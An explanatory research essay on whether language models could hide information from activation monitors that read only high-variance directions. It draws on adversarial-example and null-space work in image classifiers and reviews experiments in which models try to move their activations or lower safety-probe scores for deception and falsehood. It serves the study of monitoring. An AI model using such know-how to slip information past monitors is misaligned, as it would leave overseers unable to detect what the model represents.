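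In another version, the new class was always the next one on the list, so every cat was labeled a deer. This test is harder because the visible content consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only from what people can see would label every cat in the test set a deer and score zero. The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, consists of larger photographs in nine groups of animals.

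| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Faint change towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Faint change towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The test photographs contained no adversarial changes, so the patterns the network had learned from those changes must also occur in natural photographs and correlate with their correct classes.

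One objection is that an adversarial change might also shift the visible content very slightly towards the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that this shift could account for a small part of the accuracy with random classes. It can't easily explain the results with the next class, where the visible content pointed to the wrong class. Other networks could also learn the patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on the altered photographs, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

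Ilyas and colleagues also worked out mathematically what happens when a classifier has to withstand such changes. They assumed two bell-shaped classes with the same spread. For a direction with variance σ², robust training gives the same classifier as ordinary training would if the variance were

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the size of the allowed change. This adds between 1/λ and 2/λ to every variance, so it works much like the penalty α in ridge regression. With 1/λ = 1, a direction with variance 100 loses about 2% of its weight in the classifier. One with variance 0.0101, like the direction that carried the bit in the thousand-direction example, has its weight divided by about 110. If the same holds for probes, a developer who trains a monitor to withstand small disturbances will also make it less able to read quiet directions.

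### What the faint patterns are worth

The result has also held up on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the version of the experiment with random classes on five datasets of small images. Networks trained only on the faint changes were right 59% of the time on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%.

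They also trained networks to withstand adversarial changes, which discourages the use of non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of robust training, so the drop only roughly measures how much the faint patterns contribute. On images with added noise, blur or altered contrast, the robust networks did better on four of the five datasets. For retinal scans, accuracy rose from 28% to 61%. The faint patterns therefore improved accuracy on familiar data but often reduced it when the data changed.

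*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead classifiers even in unmodified photographs. It identifies test photographs on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones. It also describes a more basic objection, raised in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained on labels. If so, they are better understood as shortcuts for a particular task than as general facts about the pictures. They would still be information that the classifier uses, but we could learn less from them about language models, which learn mostly by predicting text.

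Some adversarial examples involve no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fool a classifier, but a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from changes that exploit non-robust features. An adversarial example is therefore evidence that a classifier is sensitive to a faint change. Showing that the change carries information requires a further test, such as training a new network on the altered pictures.

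Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't require informative patterns. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular class. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting pictures varied along, using the participation ratio

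(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the jth principal component. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. What the classifier accepts as a cat thus extends in almost every direction, and nearly any picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the classifiers with lower-dimensional regions tended to be harder to fool, but even the most robust ones were far from the dimensionality of real photographs. More than a decade after researchers discovered adversarial examples, nobody has eliminated them.

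The participation ratio can't establish that the directions along which photographs barely vary contain no information, or that classifiers respond to them only because training didn't prevent it. In the thousand-direction example, the ratio would be about 12, even though the direction with the lowest variance held the bit that mattered. Salvatore and colleagues' account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, since a classifier could use real information in some low-variance directions and respond arbitrarily in others.

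### Fine detail that people can hardly see

Other studies sort image content by spatial frequency, where the high frequencies are the fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs with only the high frequencies kept. The resulting images were nearly invisible, and the researchers had to rescale the pixels to a variance of 1 to display them. Accuracy was nevertheless above 50%, compared with 76% for a network given whole photographs. With only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

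These networks learned only from filtered pictures, so the result shows that fine detail contains information about the class, but an ordinary classifier might ignore it. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence that ordinary classifiers use it. They trained a network on whole CIFAR-10 photographs, then split test photographs into low and high frequencies and showed it each part separately. They present eight photographs for which the network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong. People can barely make out the high-frequency part, while the low-frequency part looks almost the same to them as the original. Since they selected these eight, they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

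Wang and colleagues trained networks on only high or only low frequencies, then tested them on whole photographs. The networks trained on high frequencies scored between 9% and 20%, little better than guessing, while those trained on low frequencies scored between 62% and 77%. The choice of test images may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, who tested their networks on filtered pictures. A network that has seen only fine detail may fail when strong low frequencies are present, even if it has learned to read the detail well. Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on whole photographs learn low frequencies first, much as the small networks in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments learned easy features first.

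One of their checks matters more for truncated monitors than the frequency results. They split each picture by the strength of its patterns instead of their fineness, using singular value decomposition, which writes the grid of pixels as a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. Far fewer pictures then behaved like the eight examples, meaning that the weaker part decided the answer. This decomposition ranks patterns within one picture, while principal components rank directions across a whole dataset, so it isn't quite the right test. Still, it suggests that results about high frequencies may not carry over to low-variance directions.

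Adversarial changes can be concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found this for changes made against a robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier, whereas those made against a standard one contained relatively more high frequencies than natural photographs do. Many researchers nevertheless inferred from such work that adversarial changes are mainly high-frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) dispute this general claim in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They measured which frequencies in an adversarial change most affected a classifier's output. For standard classifiers, these were high on CIFAR-10 but low to middling on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

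They then removed frequencies during training. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting almost all of the highest quarter made little or no difference on the two ImageNet datasets. Yin and colleagues' result shows that the fine detail in ImageNet photographs is enough to classify more than half of them, but a network that also receives the coarse structure seems to need very little of that detail. This illustrates how information can be present without being used much, though the comparison is rough because the two papers divide up the frequencies differently.

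Recent results mostly suggest that the frequencies that matter differ between classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that a standard ImageNet classifier relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the effective part of an adversarial change lay at middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, but at low and middle frequencies in transformers. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that adversarial changes depended on middle and high frequencies.

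### Directions that the classifier ignores

Unlike adversarial examples, which are small changes with large effects, changes in a network's null space can be large and have no effect. In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) trained a fully connected network to read MNIST digits. Each digit has 784 pixels, but the first layer has only 32 units, each computing one weighted sum, so at least 784 − 32 = 752 directions in pixel space have no influence on anything the network computes. When Li and Short removed the part of a digit that lay in those directions, they removed most of what was visible. The remainder looked like noise to a person, yet the network classified it exactly as before.

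The finding depends heavily on the network's design. Li and Short note that convolutional networks usually have no null space of this kind. According to *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024), an image transformer always has one if its image patches contain more values than the vectors it turns them into. A 32 × 32 pixel patch in three colours has 3,072 values, so a model that turns it into a vector of 768 numbers ignores at least 2,304 directions per patch.

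The classifier itself ignores these directions, so nothing in them can affect its answer. A monitor's null space is more worrying because the monitored model may still use directions that the monitor ignores.

### From pixels to activations

The image experiments support one part of the case against truncated monitors. A network can learn to depend on a pattern that predicts the right answer but accounts for almost none of the variance in the network's input.

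However, the mismatch between variance and importance may be larger in pixels than in activations. Training shapes activations, and Ziyin and colleagues give theoretical reasons why the variance of activations should follow importance to some extent. The variance of a pixel pattern depends only on the photographs, which training doesn't change.

A pattern that is faint in the pixels may be strong in the activations a monitor reads. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the penultimate layer resembled those of a target photograph. With a standard classifier, the result still looked more like the unrelated photograph than the target. New networks trained on such pictures with the targets' labels correctly classified about 88% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs. A monitor reading only the main components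 of the pixels could easily miss such a barely visible change, while one reading the main components of the penultimate layer might well detect it, because the activations there resemble the target's.

The analogy is not evidence about whether a model would hide information intentionally. In the adversarial experiments, an optimiser outside the classifier chose each change to the image, usually by calculating how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Non-robust features also occur naturally in photographs, and the classifier relies on them because they help it predict labels. It had no monitor to avoid and no incentive to move information between sets of directions.

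## Can a model choose where its information goes

An outside optimiser alters an adversarial image, but a language model that hid information from a monitor would have to change its own activations, precisely enough to affect some directions without affecting others. Several groups have tested whether models can do this when asked. In these tests, "control" means only that activations shift in the requested direction, and doesn't imply that the model has intentions or is aware of its activations.

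### Learning a direction from labelled sentences

Most of the tests borrow from neurofeedback, a technique in which a person watches a live display of their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and learns to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the technique to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They took short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts, averaged a model's activations over each sentence, and measured how far the average lay along one chosen direction. Sentences above the median got the label 1 and the others got 0. They then put up to 256 labelled sentences in the model's prompt and told it that the labels reflected its activations, but not which direction they measured.

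The directions included seven principal components, from the 1st to the 512th, and the weight vector of a probe that separates moral from immoral sentences. For each direction, Ji-An and colleagues set three tasks. In the reporting task, the model predicted the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, it wrote a new sentence that should earn a given label. In implicit control, they supplied a random sentence, so the model could only change how it processed the words. They measured control with the same calculation as d′, taking the difference between the average positions when the model aimed for label 1 and for label 0, then dividing by the spread.

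In Llama 3.1 8B, reporting and control worked best for the morality direction. Among the principal components, the model generally did better on early ones than on late ones, and its control of the 2nd was significantly stronger than its control of the 512th. Implicit control followed a similar pattern but was much weaker, and in early layers it was close to zero. A linear classifier with direct access to the activations predicted the labels far more accurately than the models did, so the activations contained enough information for much better reports.

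### Why this counts against quiet directions

Low variance alone can't explain the poor control of late components, because the measure divides each shift by the spread along that direction. A shift of 5 along a direction with a spread of 10 counts as 0.5, and so does a shift of 0.05 along a direction with a spread of 0.1. Low-variance directions therefore need much smaller shifts to get the same score, and the models still did worse on them.

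The models also had trouble moving a late component without moving others. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the targeted component by the average effect on the rest. In both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, this ratio was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They infer that the models can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the smaller model. An instruction aimed at the 512th component typically moved other components more, so a model that tried to put a message in that component on request would probably also disturb directions that a truncated monitor keeps.

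Ji-An and colleagues conclude that monitors should focus on directions that models control poorly. By their results, these would include the late components, which a truncated monitor drops.

The experiment covers less of the quiet end of the spectrum than a reader might assume from the number 512, though. The researchers fitted the components on 600 sentences, and 600 averages can vary along at most 599 directions, so nearly 3,500 dimensions of the smaller model lay outside the test. With so few sentences, the 512th component also depends heavily on which sentences were sampled, and it may not match any direction the network uses. Failure to control it is therefore weak evidence about a quiet direction that the network does use. Meaning also seems to matter, as well as variance, but the researchers chose only one direction per layer for its meaning, so the experiment can't show how well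 a model would control a direction that is both meaningful and quiet.

### What the words give away

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model could succeed at such tasks without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, the model can get a 1 by writing about another kind act. It only has to learn which sentences score high, and an outsider could learn that from the same examples. The objection also applies to implicit control, where a supplied sentence replaces the model's own. The model may already have prepared to write about a kind act, and that preparation could still affect its activations on the supplied words.

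Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the reporting task. They trained linear classifiers to predict labels derived from principal components at later layers, using only the vectors that enter the model's first layer, averaged over the sentence. These averages contain little information beyond which words are present, but the classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions. The researchers also shuffled the morality labels before training the probe, which produced a direction unrelated to morality. Reporting accuracy for that direction fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

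Early components may therefore be easier to report because the words predict them better. The difference between early and late components may have little to do with a model's access to its own activations. This explanation doesn't make it more likely that a model uses quiet directions deliberately. If a model shifts its activations mainly by choosing different words, that choice is visible in the text.

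### Holding the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues told four Llama and Qwen models to try to raise a score while repeating the same sentence for 50 turns, so that the models could not raise it by changing their words. The score, from 0 to 100, came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In some sessions a higher probe output raised the score, in others a lower output raised it, and in the rest the score was random. A model that can control its activations should end with a higher probe output in the first kind of session than in the second. A rise during a session is not enough to show control, because sentiment readings at the middle layer rose in all three kinds of session, including those with random scores.

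Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Sixty of the 120 measured the model's activations, and the rest measured its stated opinion of the sentence. Of the 60 on activations, 24 were significant in the expected direction and about a dozen were significant in the opposite direction. Feedback seems to shift activations in ways often unrelated to the goal. All the effects were smaller than half a standard deviation, and telling the models that a probe on their activations produced the score didn't help. Aoki and colleagues add that failure on this task doesn't rule out the ability.

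In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated word choice from activation control in a larger study. They tested ten open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 42 readouts, or scores computed from activations. Of these, six were ordinary concept probes, twelve measured how sharply the activations turn from token to token, and another twelve measured activations along directions that a separate language model couldn't reconstruct from the sentence.

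The remaining twelve readouts matter most for quiet directions. The researchers fitted principal components on 20,000 sentences and grouped those ranked 20–199, 200–999 and 1,000–2,999 into three bands. At each of two depths, they drew 100 random directions within each band and kept the two hardest to predict from simple properties of the text, such as sentence length. These readouts go much deeper into the spectrum than Ji-An and colleagues' 512th component, and the larger sample should make the components more reliable.

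In the first experiment, each of five models wrote sentences for itself and for the other four. When one model wrote for another, the researchers computed the score from the second model's activations on the sentence and showed it to the writer. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. The other three moved theirs by less than a point.

But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. A statistical model that combined each writer's skill with each subject's susceptibility, fitted only to pairs of different models, also predicted how far Gemma and Qwen moved their own scores. So access to their own activations gave them no measurable advantage over an outside writer, which has only sentences and scores to work from. Aoki and colleagues' explanation therefore works even for readouts that the researchers designed to be hard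 to guess from the text.

In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence at each of 30 turns, so the models wrote nothing. They compared sessions that asked for a high score with sessions that asked for a low one, after subtracting the results of matching sessions with random scores. By the last turn, the gap between the two goals' scores was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B. In the other seven models, the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

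These effects appear to be real but very small. On this scale, the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences lie 100 points apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21 points, so 1.8 points is less than a tenth of that.

Baldelli and colleagues plot the effect on each readout but give no totals for the three component bands. They report that, in the two Qwen models, most of the effect appeared two-thirds of the way through the network and hardly any at one-third. The overall average of 1.8 points is almost no guide to the effect in the quietest band, which supplied only four of the 42 readouts. The average would be the same if those four had moved by about 19 points each and the others not at all, or if those four had not moved and the other 38 had moved by an average of 2.0 points.

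### Trying to move a safety monitor

Baldelli and colleagues then repeated the fixed-sentence test with eight of the models and six monitors, which detected falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. The monitors used learned weighted averages of whole activations rather than a few principal components. Each fixed sentence was one the monitor already flagged, such as a false statement for the falsehood monitor.

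No model lowered its average score across the monitors when told to. Qwen3.5 27B's scores under the two instructions were about one point apart, but only because it raised the score more when asked to raise it. In three other models, the score was up to a point higher when they were asked to lower it than when they were asked to raise it, mostly when the prompt had told them what the monitor detected. Letting the models reason in writing before the sentence produced larger differences in both directions, but none lasted.

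The monitors' own instability had a much bigger effect. Over a session, the score for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. In a long conversation, a sentence's score could therefore cross an alarm threshold without any control by the model.

### Thinking about bread while copying a sentence

Models do much better when the instruction names a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Activations on the sentence's tokens moved towards the word's direction in both cases, but further when the models were told to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found the same in a model that processes both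 images and text. At layers 37 to 61, the signal was stronger for 95 to 99% of concepts when the model was told to imagine the object than when it was told not to think about it.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. To find the direction for bread, they took a model's activation after a request to describe bread and subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words. They measured how far the activations lay along that direction while the model copied one of 50 neutral sentences. The benchmark combines six measures. Five are in standard deviations, and the one for intensity is a rank correlation.

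| What the instruction asked for | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 0.74 | 16.06 |
| Think about it, measured on the weakest type of word | −0.54 | 4.03 |
| Don't think about it (positive means below baseline) | −0.35 | 1.45 |
| Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Think about it in one part of the sentence | −0.22 | 6.77 |
| Think about it at one particular layer | −0.04 | 0.05 |

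Most models could strengthen a concept on request, and many could make its strength follow the requested order. They could also raise it in a requested part of the sentence, though their timing was imprecise. No model could confine it to a requested layer. When asked to think about the concept only on punctuation or only on adjectives, essentially none concentrated it there.

The overall score ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. The score is a geometric mean, so one weak measure pulls it down. A model with full marks on four measures and none for suppression or layer targeting would score only about 0.59. Llama's 0.538 is close to that maximum for a model without those two abilities. For three of the measures, full marks means slightly more than the best of the 25 models achieved.

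The score didn't rise with model size, and within most families newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may control their activations in subtler ways that the benchmark misses, perhaps within the space that Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads. They have no direct evidence for this.

Suppression is the measure closest to hiding, and it was weak in almost every model. For most models, an instruction not to think about bread left the concept at about the level it had when the prompt didn't mention bread. Only Gemma 4 31B pushed it well below that level, by 1.45 standard deviations. Because the instruction itself mentions bread, returning to the baseline takes some control, but that may only mean the model doesn't carry the word over into the sentence it is copying. A monitor for the concept would then detect little because the concept might not be there.

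A simple mechanism could explain much of this. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on 14 open models and found the effect in all of them, down to one with about 0.3 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The paper suggests that an instruction to think about a word may mark some tokens as worth attending to, so that later tokens copy more of their content. If so, the instruction determines how strongly the concept appears along directions that the weights have already set. Nobody has yet traced the mechanism in enough detail to confirm this.

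### Control from a prompt and control from training

All the results so far concern in-context control, where the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. The model receives an instruction or a score as tokens, which can affect later activations only through connections built in training. If training built no connection from "lower the score" to a particular quiet direction, more turns of feedback won't create one.

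Training can create one, because it changes the weights. Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that fine-tuning can teach models to lower probe scores.

Ji-An and colleagues compare models to animals and people, who can learn through neurofeedback to control a single neuron. That learning usually takes hours or days, long enough for the connections between neurons to change, which the researchers compare to updating a model's weights. Even then, subjects more readily learn to control readings that follow the usual patterns of their recorded brain activity. By this analogy, training might improve a model's control of late components, which it controls poorly from a prompt, although they might still be harder to learn to control than early ones.

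Models develop in-context control during training. Kowalski and colleagues ran their benchmark on successive versions of two Olmo models, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. The score was between about 0.09 and 0.23 early on, reached about 0.38 by the end of pre-training, and finished at 0.40 for the larger model and 0.42 for the smaller one. No stage of training explicitly rewarded control over activations. Better instruction-following probably explains part of the increase, since a model that doesn't follow the prompt can't score well. Because control can increase with training, a negative result for one model may not hold for its successor. Kowalski and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the measurement for each new generation. They also recommend against training models on the benchmark or against monitors, because this could hide the ability instead of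 removing it.

However, a change that comes from training isn't necessarily a choice by the model. If training moves information to different directions, the model may then use those directions for every input, whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

### Where a suppressed concept goes

None of these studies found displaced information in low-variance directions. Kowalski and colleagues measured activations along only one direction per concept, so they couldn't detect anything at right angles to it, in the measurement's null space. When the reading for bread stayed at its baseline, the model may have stopped representing bread, never carried it into the copied sentence, or represented it along other directions. They can't tell from their data which of these happened.

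Ji-An et al. and Baldelli et al. measured quiet directions, but they tested whether activations moved along them on request, not whether the movement encoded any content. An instruction to lower a score might shift activations along a quiet direction by the same amount whatever the model is processing, in which case the shift would carry no information about that content.

A more informative experiment would test how well a concept can be decoded from the high-variance and low-variance components separately, and whether an instruction changes the balance between them. Researchers would first fit the principal components on ordinary text and then keep them fixed, because the instruction might change how the components rank by variance. They would give a model one of several concepts to remember while it copied a fixed sentence. In half the trials, they would also tell it to keep the usual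 reading for that concept low. At the end, the model would answer a question that depended on the concept, because otherwise the reading could fall just because the model had dropped the concept.

A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so the model could answer the final question by using the concept's name in the prompt, without carrying any information through the copied sentence. The researchers would have to block later tokens from attending directly to the prompt so that the answer depended on the activations they were measuring.

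They would then rescale all components to equal variance and train one reader on the first k components and another on the rest. They would test both on new sentences, with shuffled labels as a control. If the instruction had moved the concept into quiet directions, accuracy would fall on the first k components but hold steady or rise on the rest, and a reader of the whole activation would do about as well as before. If the model had dropped the concept, all three readers would get worse. Any signal in the quiet components would have to exceed the noise from rounding.

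The researchers could test whether the model uses the information in the quiet components by swapping only those components between two runs with different concepts and checking whether the final answer changes to match the swapped-in concept. If the answer changed this way only when the model had been told to keep the reading low, that would be direct evidence that the instruction changed where the model keeps its information.
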